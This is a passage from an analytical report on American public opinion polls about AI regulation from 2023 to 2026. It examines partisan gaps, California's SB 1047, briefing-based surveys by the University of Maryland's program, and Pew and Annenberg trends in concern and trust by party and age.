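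Trump promised to revoke the order, and in July 2024 the Republican platform called it "dangerous" and said it imposed left-wing ideas (Fortune, 2024). AIPI's July poll, taken at about the time of the convention, found that 43 percent of Republicans favored repeal, 20 points more than Democrats. That gap is too large to be chance. Trump and Biden voters in the same poll differed much less on the substance of regulation. Thirty-one percent of Trump voters and 30 percent of Biden voters wanted rules on AI to be as strict as possible. Another 44 percent of Trump voters and 35 percent of Biden voters wanted to remove barriers but add safety regulations, and only 3 and 5 percent wanted to remove all regulations.

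Even so, fewer than half of Republicans backed repealing the order, which their party's platform had promised to do. Some had probably never heard of it. Many respondents seem to have been guessing about what the order did, since 23 percent of Democrats also favored repeal.

In fall 2026 the parties' positions were reversed. Trump and six large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The AI Policy Institute found that 88 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats supported it. Democratic support for Trump's accord was close to Republican support for Biden's order three years earlier. Support within the president's own party differed more, with Republicans more enthusiastic about the accord than Democrats had apparently been about the order. Some Democrats may also have found voluntary commitments too weak.

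*Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from September 15 and 16, 2026. Republicans and Democrats differed more over Trump's handling of AI than over whether safety or innovation was the higher priority. Forty percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats approved of his handling of AI, while 73 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats chose safety over innovation. The toplines do not list a sponsor.

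That poll also suggests that AI was a weak point for Trump among Republicans. Seventy-seven percent of them approved of his performance overall, almost twice the share who approved of his performance on AI. Forty-two percent were not sure about his performance on AI.

### The division among Trump voters

In a May 2026 poll, Politico asked whether it was more important to make AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, or to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, those who identified with the MAGA movement split evenly, 42 percent to 42 percent, while 54 percent of the other Trump voters chose safety.

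Fifty-five percent of MAGA voters said the administration had done enough to ensure that the country led the world on AI, compared with 43 percent of non-MAGA Trump voters. Fifty-one percent of non-MAGA Trump voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, compared with 42 percent of MAGA voters. People who identify with MAGA are by definition closer to Trump, so some may have been following his position on AI. The two groups may also differ in age, education or views on China, and the published figures do not adjust for these differences.

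Only 13 percent of Trump voters of either kind wanted the government to stay out and leave AI to the market, while about three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Dean Ball, AIPI's skeptical partner in the California poll, had since been the lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He told Politico that Republican voters were not accepting the idea that no regulation was best.

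MAGA voters were less divided when asked about pausing AI development. In an October 2026 CNBC poll, 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent favored a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). This is consistent with the even split in May because the option to continue included the prospect of regulation.

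Republican support for particular safeguards could be very high when the question suited Republicans. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had Morning Consult poll 750 Republican voters in May 2026. The group's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) found that 81 percent thought the federal government should be able to delay a new AI system's release if national security experts found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat, and 77 percent supported Trump negotiating an agreement with China on AI. Both questions mentioned people Republicans tend to trust, and the first assumed that experts had already confirmed the danger. The results show that Republican voters would accept such powers under favorable conditions, but give little evidence of how they would react if a Democratic president used them.

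Republican voters also disagreed with their party's leaders on state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have covered bills like SB 1047. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that Republican voters opposed the ban by 50 percent to 31 percent. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 20 percent of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The most common answer in both parties was to let states act until Congress did.

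### Whether AI policy moved votes

The AI Policy Institute tried to show politicians that regulating AI would win votes. On January 15, 2024, it asked 1,021 voters to choose between two candidates in their district. One supported regulating AI because the risks were so large, and the other wanted a hands-off policy because the economic benefits could be so significant. The institute's *New Poll* of that month reports that 76 percent chose the candidate who supported regulation, as did 71 percent of Republicans and 84 percent of people 65 and over.

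AIPI then showed the voters statements by politicians without naming the speakers and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Statements from both parties about responsible regulation did well, while one by the Republican senator Ted Cruz that dismissed concerns about AI did worst. Hiding the names was a sensible way to test the arguments, but voters in a real election also know the candidates' parties and other positions, so a Republican who prefers the pro-regulation candidate in this test may still never vote for a Democrat.

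In its July 2024 California poll, AIPI posed a question closer to a real decision by asking whether people would be more likely to vote for or against their state representative if that person had supported SB 1047.

| Effect of a legislator's support for SB 1047 (%) | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inclined to support the legislator | 38 | 47 | 29 | 30 |
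| More inclined to oppose the legislator | 16 | 11 | 15 | 25 |
| No difference | 47 | 42 | 56 | 45 |

Supporting the bill looked safe for a legislator and mildly helpful with Democrats. Among Republicans, the shares more and less likely to vote for a legislator who supported it were only 5 points apart, a gap that could easily be chance. Independents, whom candidates most need to persuade, were the most likely to say that a legislator's support would make no difference.

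Even the 38 percent probably overstates how many voters would be swayed by a legislator's vote on SB 1047. Respondents had just answered a dozen questions about the bill, while most voters would never learn how their representative had voted on it. The question also did not measure how many people would change their vote, since a Democrat who would be "more likely" to support a Democratic legislator was probably going to do so anyway.

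Other evidence from the period suggests that very few voters would have named AI as the biggest issue. In December 2023 Echelon Insights asked 1,012 likely voters to name the biggest issue facing the country. The most common answers in its *December 2023 Omnibus Topline* (2023) were the cost of living (21 percent), political corruption (16), jobs and the economy (13) and immigration (12). AI was not among the top eight, the lowest of which were at 4 percent. In July 2024 Fortune wrote that AI had become a popular topic of discussion but not yet a top concern for voters. AIPI itself described AI in press releases as "less salient" than other political issues.

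AIPI responded that this would change. In January 2024, 73 percent of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue for them. In June 2026, after rapid progress in AI, 74 percent still expected it to become more important. People's forecasts of their own priorities are therefore weak evidence that an issue will soon decide elections.

Neither party gained a clear advantage on AI. In January 2024, 32 percent of voters trusted Biden more on the issue, 29 percent trusted Trump more, and 36 percent were not sure. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage.

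In early 2026, the AI Policy Institute also surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. Its *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81 percent of each group preferred regulatory guardrails to no regulation. Support that broad makes it safe for a candidate to favor guardrails, but it gives voters little reason to prefer one candidate over another unless one openly opposes such rules.

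## Surveys that brief people on both sides before asking

Most of the campaign polls described a policy in a few sentences and asked for an immediate answer. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, first has people spend about 20 minutes working through briefings and arguments on both sides. It asked registered voters about nine AI proposals in February 2024 and adults about six of those in the summer of 2025. In 2024, Democrats were clearly more favorable than Republicans to most of the proposals, but by 2025 the difference had disappeared.

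### From briefing to decision

For each proposal, respondents read a short explanation of the problem and the policy. They usually then read arguments for and against, and rate each one as very or somewhat convincing or unconvincing. Next they score the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 means "just tolerable", and then say whether they favor or oppose it. They do this alone and online, without discussion. Participedia's *Public Consultation Survey* (2023) therefore describes the method as a middle ground between ordinary polls and citizen assemblies. Experts from each side review the text in advance for accuracy and balance, and check that the arguments are the strongest their side has. Kull and colleagues changed the 2024 text in response to these reviews.

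The Program for Public Consultation developed the method because when people know little about an issue, small changes in wording can shift their answers. The California polls on SB 1047 had this weakness. A briefing gives everyone the same facts, and a policy that is popular only because people haven't heard the arguments against it should lose support.

The program still has to choose how to word its briefings. The 2024 briefing compared testing AI with testing new drugs, which favors testing. One of the supporters' arguments described people who lost their homes after an AI program wrongly accused them of fraud, while the opponents' arguments were mostly general ones about cost and innovation. On testing, though, the opponents' argument came after the supporters'.

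A bigger limitation is that most voters never receive such a briefing. The results estimate what the public would think if it knew more, but they don't reliably predict how people will react to a bill they know only from a headline or an attack ad. They also don't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind, because the program did not ask for opinions beforehand or survey an unbriefed comparison group. Stanford researchers did use control groups when 202 Americans discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law in October 2025, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

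### Nine proposals in February 2024

The 3,610 registered voters in the 2024 survey came from an opt-in panel. All of them answered the questions on testing, audits and a federal agency, and a random two-thirds answered each of the other questions.

| Proposal, February 2024 | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban sharing pornographic deepfakes without consent | 86 | 87 | 85 | 2 ± 4 |
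| Ban deepfakes in campaign ads | 84 | 86 | 83 | 3 ± 4 |
| Require labels on deepfakes | 83 | 85 | 83 | 2 ± 4 |
| Work toward a treaty banning autonomous weapons | 81 | 85 | 77 | 8 ± 4 |
| Require tests of AI that makes decisions about people | 81 | 88 | 76 | 12 ± 4 |
| Let the government audit such AI | 77 | 82 | 74 | 8 ± 4 |
| Work toward a treaty and agency for large-scale AI | 77 | 84 | 71 | 13 ± 5 |
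| Create a federal AI agency | 74 | 81 | 68 | 13 ± 4 |
| Require disclosure of training on request | 72 | 81 | 67 | 14 ± 5 |

The margins of error given here are approximate. They are a third wider than the sample sizes alone would give, because the published margins (1.3 to 1.8 points for the whole sample) do not seem to account for weighting.

The parties hardly differed on deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio that look or sound real. In AIPI's poll that June, however, Democrats were 20 points more favorable than Republicans to disclosing AI in political ads. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Maryland briefing described a specific abuse that could hurt a politician of either party and offered no "not sure" option. The ban on sharing pornographic deepfakes has since become law, after the House passed it 409 to 2.

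The questions on testing, audits and disclosure concerned AI that decides who gets a loan, a job, government benefits or insurance coverage, not frontier models as such. The tests would have looked for illegal behavior, weak security and bias by race, gender or age, while SB 1047 was about weapons and cyberattacks. Support for testing is therefore only indirect evidence of support for a bill like SB 1047.

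The proposal for large-scale AI was much closer to SB 1047. Countries that signed the treaty would have had to ensure that people could always shut such systems down, and to secure the systems against hacking and misuse. An international agency would have inspected their projects. Respondents learned that some experts feared uncontrollable AI and that others saw no evidence for this. The proposal had 77 percent support, but the question asked only whether the US should work toward such a treaty, which is easier to favor than a treaty with its costs settled.

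The 0-to-10 scale shows that some of the support was lukewarm. Only 67 percent of respondents scored the large-scale AI proposal above 5, with 75 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans doing so. Another 21 percent of Republicans called it just tolerable. Because the final question was a forced choice, people who barely accepted a proposal counted the same as those who liked it.

### Which arguments people found convincing

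In the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most people found the case for regulation convincing, and many also found the case against it convincing. On testing, between 81 and 87 percent found each of the five supporting arguments convincing, compared with 49 to 66 percent for the five opposing ones. The most convincing objection was that federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and could build their own bias into the tests. The least convincing was that companies have no interest in harming their customers, so the market would solve the problem.

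Democrats and Republicans differed most on whether the private sector could deal with the risks faster than the government. That argument convinced 66 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats. They also differed on bias in AI programs, which 47 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans found a very convincing reason for tests. Tests for dangerous capabilities, with no mention of bias, might therefore have divided the parties less.

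On the federal agency, the warning about a "massive bureaucracy" convinced 52 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats. The small gap is surprising because a similar argument moved Republicans much more than Democrats in the 2023 Vanderbilt survey. The parties differed more on the argument that the agency would help the US lead in setting global standards, which convinced 85 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans. The 13-point party gap in support for the agency may exist more because Republicans are less persuaded of its benefits than because they especially dislike bureaucracy.

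### Why the party gap disappeared in 2025

The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025, using nearly the same briefings and arguments as in 2024. It did not repeat the questions on a federal agency, large-scale AI or pornographic deepfakes. The next table compares the results in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with those of 2024.

| Percent in favor, 2024 → 2025 | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
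|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 88 → 81 | 76 → 84 | 12 → −3 |
| Audits | 82 → 78 | 74 → 82 | 8 → −4 |
| Disclosure of training | 81 → 76 | 67 → 77 | 14 → −1 |
| Labels on deepfakes | 85 → 81 | 83 → 83 | 2 → −2 |
| No deepfakes in campaign ads | 86 → 78 | 83 → 83 | 3 → −5 |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | 85 → 77 | 77 → 75 | 8 → 2 |

The party gaps in 2025 have margins of error of about 5 points, so Republicans may not have become more favorable than Democrats. But the gaps on tests, audits and disclosure each changed by 12 to 15 points, roughly twice what chance could easily produce.

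The change of president plausibly explains why Republicans became more favorable to the three proposals that would give federal officials power over AI companies, but not to the other three. Those officials worked for Biden in 2024 and for Trump in 2025. Democrats have also become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Republicans were not simply copying Trump's position, because the White House had just released a plan that opposed government regulation of AI, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

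The ratings of the arguments add a clue. This table averages the five arguments on each side of the testing proposal.

| Testing proposal (%) | Democrats, 2024 → 2025 | Republicans, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Found supporting arguments convincing | 88 → 83 | 83 → 83 |
| Found opposing arguments convincing | 53 → 60 | 59 → 68 |
| Favored testing | 88 → 81 | 76 → 84 |

Democrats' support fell as they found the case for testing less convincing and the case against it more convincing. Republicans' support rose by 8 points, even though they found the case for testing no more convincing than before and the case against it more convincing. Something other than the arguments must have moved Republicans, and a likely reason is who would run the tests.

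Another possibility is that the Republicans in the 2025 sample were more inclined to agree with whatever they read. They were more likely than Democrats to find 22 of the 26 arguments convincing, including 9 of the 13 in favor of regulation. In 2024, Republicans were not more likely than Democrats to find any of those 13 convincing.

The 2024 survey sampled registered voters from Precision Sample, while the 2025 survey sampled all adults from several panels, including Cint, Dynata and Prodege. Although AI was much more prominent by 2025, the share of respondents who had read or heard a lot or some about it fell from 75 to 69 percent. The share fell from 79 to 71 percent among Democrats and stayed about the same among Republicans. The program had evidently reached a less attentive group of Democrats, which could account for part of the fall in their support for all six proposals. It is a weaker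 explanation for the increase in Republican support, which occurred on only three of the proposals.

The Program for Public Consultation defends its panels in its *Methodology*, citing a study in which its opt-in sample was nearly as accurate as probability samples. Even if the study is right, two opt-in samples can differ enough to distort a comparison between years.

In a third survey, in February 2026, Kull and colleagues asked 2,509 adults, from the same panels as in 2025, about most of the same proposals, but gave them short descriptions and no arguments. Trump was still president. Democrats were 4 points more favorable than Republicans on both tests and audits, so the small Republican lead of 2025 was probably chance or a peculiarity of that sample. The party gap was 6 points on a federal agency and 4 on a treaty for large-scale AI, compared with 13 on each in 2024. The narrowing since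 2024 therefore looks real. The change of president probably explains much of it, but the program also changed the population it surveyed and the panels it used in the same period, so the effects cannot be separated using its surveys.

The 2026 results also suggest that hearing the arguments made little difference to overall support. Without them, 78 percent favored tests and 74 percent favored audits, compared with 79 and 78 percent in 2025, when respondents heard the arguments. Support for labels on deepfakes was 6 points higher without the arguments. The surveys took place six months apart, so other factors may have affected the results. Still, the comparison suggests that the program's high totals come less from the briefing than from the proposals themselves and the lack of a "not sure" option.

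In the summer of 2026, the program asked the same short questions in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Majorities of both parties favored every AI proposal in every state and district (Program for Public Consultation, *Common Ground 2026*, 2026). The parties agreed partly because the program picked policies that had drawn bipartisan support in its earlier surveys (Program for Public Consultation, *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, 2026) and left out disclosure of training, which had the widest party gap in 2024.

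### Income and education mattered more than age

The 2025 results include breakdowns by age, income and education, which the 2024 report lacks. In the table below, the education gap is the percentage in favor among people with postgraduate degrees minus the percentage among those with a high school education or less. The income gap compares households earning above $150,000 with those earning below $30,000, and the age gap compares people aged 18 to 34 with those 65 and over.

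| Gap in points, 2025 | Education | Income | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 18 | 15 | 4 |
| Audits | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Disclosure of training | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Labels on deepfakes | 13 | 15 | −5 |
| No deepfakes in campaign ads | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | 18 | 15 | 4 |

If each group's share of the sample was close to its share of the adult population, the margins of error are 6 or 7 points for the education and age gaps and about 8 for the income gaps. All the income gaps are therefore probably real, but none of the age gaps is clearly different from zero. Support was lowest among people aged 55 to 64, averaging 70 percent across the six proposals, compared with 78 to 80 percent in the other age groups. There is no obvious reason for this, and it may be a quirk of the sample.

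The income gaps are two or three times as large as those in YouGov's national poll on SB 1047, where much of the difference came from poorer people being unsure. The Maryland respondents could not say they were unsure, so some poorer people who were unsure may have answered that they were opposed. People who read less easily may also have stopped paying attention during the long survey, and random answers would pull their support toward 50 percent. The program removed respondents who failed its attention checks, but these don't catch everyone.

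It is still surprising that people with low incomes were the least likely to want the government to test AI that screens applications for loans, benefits and insurance, since it probably poses the greatest danger to them. Education or distrust of government might explain this.

Republicans were at least as favorable to tests as Democrats, but support was 74 percent in the most Republican states and 85 percent in the most Democratic ones. Income and education may also explain this difference, since the most Republican states tend to have lower incomes and fewer graduates. Researchers cannot test this with the published tables. However, Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, released the data file for the 2024 survey, which should let researchers separate income, education and party in a much larger sample.

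## Independent surveys from 2023 to 2026: regulation, concern and trust

We can learn little about SB 1047 from surveys by pollsters with no stake in a bill, but these surveys help to distinguish three attitudes that news reports often confuse: worrying about AI, wanting more regulation of it, and trusting the government to regulate it well. In 2023 and 2024, Republicans worried more than Democrats and trusted the government less, but Democrats were more likely to want regulation. By 2026, the parties were about equally worried and Republicans trusted the government more than Democrats did, but Democrats were still more likely to want regulation.

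### Whether the government will do enough

In August 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults nationwide for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew asked whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. According to the chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 64 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans chose "not far enough", a gap of 9 points, plus or minus about 3. Sixteen percent of all adults were not sure. Pew's party figures here include people who lean toward each party.

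Even a probability panel reaches few of the people it tries to recruit. Pew's February 2026 survey, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026), had an overall response rate of 3 percent. That figure is the product of four rates: 12 percent of the people Pew had approached over the years had answered a recruitment survey, 74 percent of those invited to join the panel had agreed, 40 percent of those were still active, and 87 percent of the panelists sampled took part. Weighting may not correct for every way the other 97 percent differ.

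A year earlier, in July 2023, the party gap on a similar question was 16 points. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 75 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans worried more about too little regulation than too much. The smaller gap a year later doesn't mean the parties moved closer, because the earlier question was about chatbots and Pew put it only to the 3,813 of 5,057 respondents who had heard of ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center (2023) topline shows no "not sure" answer, so almost everyone picked a side.

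Some press accounts left out these details. Governing reported the overall figure, 67 percent, as the share of respondents, "both Democrats and Republicans", who feared too little regulation of generative AI. Pew put the question to only about three-quarters of adults, so the result showed only that about half of all adults held that view. Governing's wording also hid the difference between the parties.

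### How the question changes the party gap

Other independent pollsters worded their questions about regulation differently. In May 2023, YouGov asked Americans in a poll for The Economist how heavily the government should regulate AI. In April 2025, the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether the government should regulate AI strictly. YouGov interviewed 1,000 people for the university from April 4 to 9, according to UMass Amherst's *Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI* (2025).

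In early 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a probability sample of 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) gives the first results. The center repeated the question that summer with 1,320 people, 1,241 of whom had also answered in the spring. The market research firm Ipsos asked Americans in 2026 what they wanted regulation to achieve and published the answers in *Most Americans agree the government should regulate AI*.

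| Survey | View of regulation | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 2023 | AI should be somewhat or heavily regulated | 79 | 73 | 6 |
| Pew Research Center, July 2023 | Regulation of chatbots will not go far enough | 75 | 59 | 16 |
| McClain and colleagues, August 2024 | Regulation of AI will not go far enough | 64 | 55 | 9 |
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66 | 54 | 12 |
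| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Annenberg topline report, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Ipsos, 2026 | Government should ensure AI does not cause harm | 67 | 63 | 4 |

Democrats were more favorable every time, but the gap ranged from 4 to 24 points. Even with margins of error of about 7 points, the Annenberg gaps are probably wider than the one Pew found in 2024, but the change between spring and summer is too small to be meaningful.

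This is partly because Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had already done. In the spring, 38 percent of Republicans and 13 percent of Democrats said it had done about the right amount. Only 7 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats thought it had done too much. The parties therefore disagreed mainly over whether there was enough regulation. With Trump in office, some Republicans may have been expressing approval of the administration, and some Democrats disapproval. Pew asked its 2024 question under Biden, when Democrats had less reason to expect the government to do too little.

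Annenberg published two different figures from the same survey for the share of independents who thought the government had done too little, 72 percent in the press release and 61 percent in the topline report. In the topline, the center counted people who had not named a party as independents, which may explain the difference. The group had only 162 people and a margin of error of about 10 points, so neither figure is very useful.

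In the Ipsos survey, the gap between the parties varied with the purpose of regulation. Democrats and Republicans were 4 points apart on whether the government should prevent harm, 5 points apart on preventing widespread job losses (52 percent of Democrats to 47 percent of Republicans), 14 on making AI fair and nondiscriminatory (47 percent to 33) and 28 on evaluating its environmental impact (56 percent to 28). The 4-point gap is the most relevant to SB 1047, which was about catastrophic harm, although "harm" from an AI system's outputs could mean anything from bad medical advice to a biological weapon.

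A Fox News poll from May 2026 showed a similar contrast. Balara reported that 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans prioritized protecting the public interest. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

The UMass researchers went further than these pollsters and concluded that Democrats and Republicans were "of one mind" on regulation. The two parties' figures in their poll were 12 points apart, with a margin of error of roughly 8. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) explains that party made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age.

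Ideology and party overlap so much that comparing people of the same ideology removes much of what most readers mean by a party difference. A sample of 1,000 could also miss a remaining difference of several points. The analysis suggests that conservative views may matter more than the Republican label, but the 12-point gap still exists.

Most Americans want more regulation, according to the independent surveys. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Americans thought neither the government nor business was doing enough. A year later, 48 percent of the 1,099 citizens in a YouGov (2026) survey wanted AI to be much more regulated, and another 27 percent wanted it somewhat more regulated.

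Fewer people had a view on which level of government should act. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent thought the federal government should take the lead, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent were not sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government (57 percent to 47), and 15 percent of each party chose the states. Annenberg did not ask what should happen if Congress does nothing, a condition that seems to have mattered in the California polls.

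### Concern about AI

Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. Views within each party also changed over those years, which the overall figures do not show.

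Republicans were initially more concerned about AI than Democrats. In 2021, 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and the national total implies that about 45 percent of Republicans were. By 2023, the shares had risen to 46 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans. In June 2025, they were 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025).

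The change of president explains little of the increase among Democrats, because 15 of the 20 points came before 2024, while Biden was in office. The change may have more to do with the 9-point fall among Republicans after 2023, but many other things also affect worry about AI.

Democrats may since have become more worried than Republicans. In February 2026, 43 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, a gap of 6 points (±3), while 33 and 29 percent expected a negative effect on themselves personally. Democrats were also slightly more pessimistic in Annenberg's surveys that year, though those gaps could be due to chance. In UMass's April 2025 survey, 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity.

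One party's supporters can worry more about AI than the other's without wanting more regulation of it. AllSides' *Here's Where Republicans and Democrats Agree on Artificial Intelligence* cites Pew results from 2022 in which 80 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of Democrats were concerned about AI making important life decisions for people. But 39 percent of Republicans thought the government would not go far enough in regulating driverless cars, compared with 69 percent of Democrats.

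Distrust of the government may explain this combination. Someone who fears AI but expects regulators to make things worse has little reason to ask for more regulation. But in early 2026 most Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and most also said it had done too little. People can lack confidence because they expect regulators to interfere badly or because they expect them not to act. Bad interference was probably the more common worry among Republicans under Biden, and inaction among Democrats under Trump, although Pew did not ask people for their reasons.

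### Trust in the government changes sides

The Pew Research Center asked in 2024 and again in February 2026 how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table gives the share in each party who had "not too much" confidence or none, from figures Pew published in 2026.

| Little or no confidence (%), 2024 → 2026 | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
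|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the US government to regulate AI | 62 → 67 | 54 → 74 | 70 → 61 | −16 → 13 |
| In US companies to develop and use AI | 59 → 59 | 59 → 65 | 60 → 53 | −1 → 12 |

Distrust of the government went from being 16 points higher among Republicans to 13 points higher among Democrats, a shift of 29 points. Each gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance cannot explain the change. In 2026 Pew also began adjusting its weighting for how people had voted in 2024, but this only slightly alters the mix of people within each party and could not have caused such a large shift.

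The change of president is the most likely cause. Democrats lost confidence while Republicans gained it, as one would expect if people answer partly according to who runs the government. News about AI, such as a string of accidents or a failed attempt at regulation, would normally push both parties in the same direction.

The timing fits too. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 percent of Republicans did, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. The wording differed slightly from that of the August 2024 survey, but the results suggest that the parties had changed places within seven months. In the same March survey, 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI, so Democrats had not lost faith in regulators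 generally. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China.

Democrats were probably reacting partly to Trump's policy, and not only to his party. They were more likely than Republicans to want regulation, and the University of Maryland noted that the White House's AI plan of July 2025 opposed it, so they had good reason to doubt that the government would regulate AI well. This explanation fits Republicans less well, since most of them had also worried about too little regulation in 2024, yet they became more confident under an administration that resisted it. Loyalty to a Republican president seems a simpler explanation, though some may think that effective regulation means light regulation.

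Democrats also lost confidence in AI companies and Republicans gained some. The president does not run these companies, which suggests that who was president was not the only factor. The party gap on companies moved by 13 points, a little under half as much as the gap on the government. Perhaps people saw the companies as allies of the administration, or perhaps Democrats became more suspicious of AI in general.

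Partisan feeling explains the change in distrust better than it explains the overall level. Most Democrats in 2024 (54 percent) and most Republicans in 2026 (61 percent) lacked confidence in a government led by their own party.

### AI compared with immigration and the economy

Annenberg's spring survey found a 24-point party gap, the widest in the table of regulation questions. *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* (2026), ScienceBlog's report on the survey, nevertheless said that Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little "in roughly equal measure". It put the partisan gap on almost every other issue at 65 to 76 points and said that on AI regulation the gap "shrinks to almost nothing".

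ScienceBlog's comparison mixes up two questions. The gaps of 65 to 76 points come from a question about whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Harris would have done better, so the 65-point gap that ScienceBlog gave as the low end for other issues was actually the figure for AI. The article gives the correct figures further down.

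When people answered the same question about eight issues, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation. It was about 10 points smaller than the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy, which were 75 or 76 points. AI regulation also had the largest share who thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same, at 22 percent of each party, compared with 7 percent of Democrats and 6 percent of Republicans on immigration. Annenberg's researchers suggest that the issue may be too new for the parties to have settled positions on it.

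Asking voters to compare Harris with Trump mainly measures which of them people prefer. To find out how much less divisive AI is than immigration, a pollster would have to ask about policies on both, such as whether the government has done too little to secure the border and whether it has done too little to regulate AI. The published Annenberg results support the claim that AI was less partisan than other major issues in 2026, but they don't include such a comparison, so they don't show how large the difference was.

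### Age

Young adults used to be much less concerned about AI than older people, but by 2026 the difference had almost disappeared. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives Pew's figures for each year.

| More concerned than excited (%) | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | −12 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | −16 |
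| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | −19 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | −20 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | −9 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | −4 |

The 20-point gap in 2024 was certainly real, since its margin of error was about 5 points, but the 4-point gap in 2026 could be due to chance. Most of the narrowing came from the youngest group, whose concern rose by 16 points in two years. People aged 50 to 64 became less concerned over the same period, and McClain and Park do not explain why.

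Fear of job losses may be one reason concern about AI rose among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. That share also rose among people in their 30s and 40s, from 66 to 74 percent, but their concern about AI increased by only 4 points, so fear of job losses is unlikely to be the only cause of the increase among the young.

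Young adults have become the most pessimistic age group about AI's long-term effects. In August 2024, 31 percent of both the youngest and the oldest adults expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over 20 years. In February 2026, Pew asked about the impact on society, and 48 percent of people under 30 expected it to be negative, compared with 35 percent of those 65 and over. Part of this 13-point gap exists because more of the older group were unsure (21 percent, compared with 8 percent of those under 30). Among people with an opinion, the gap is about 8 points.

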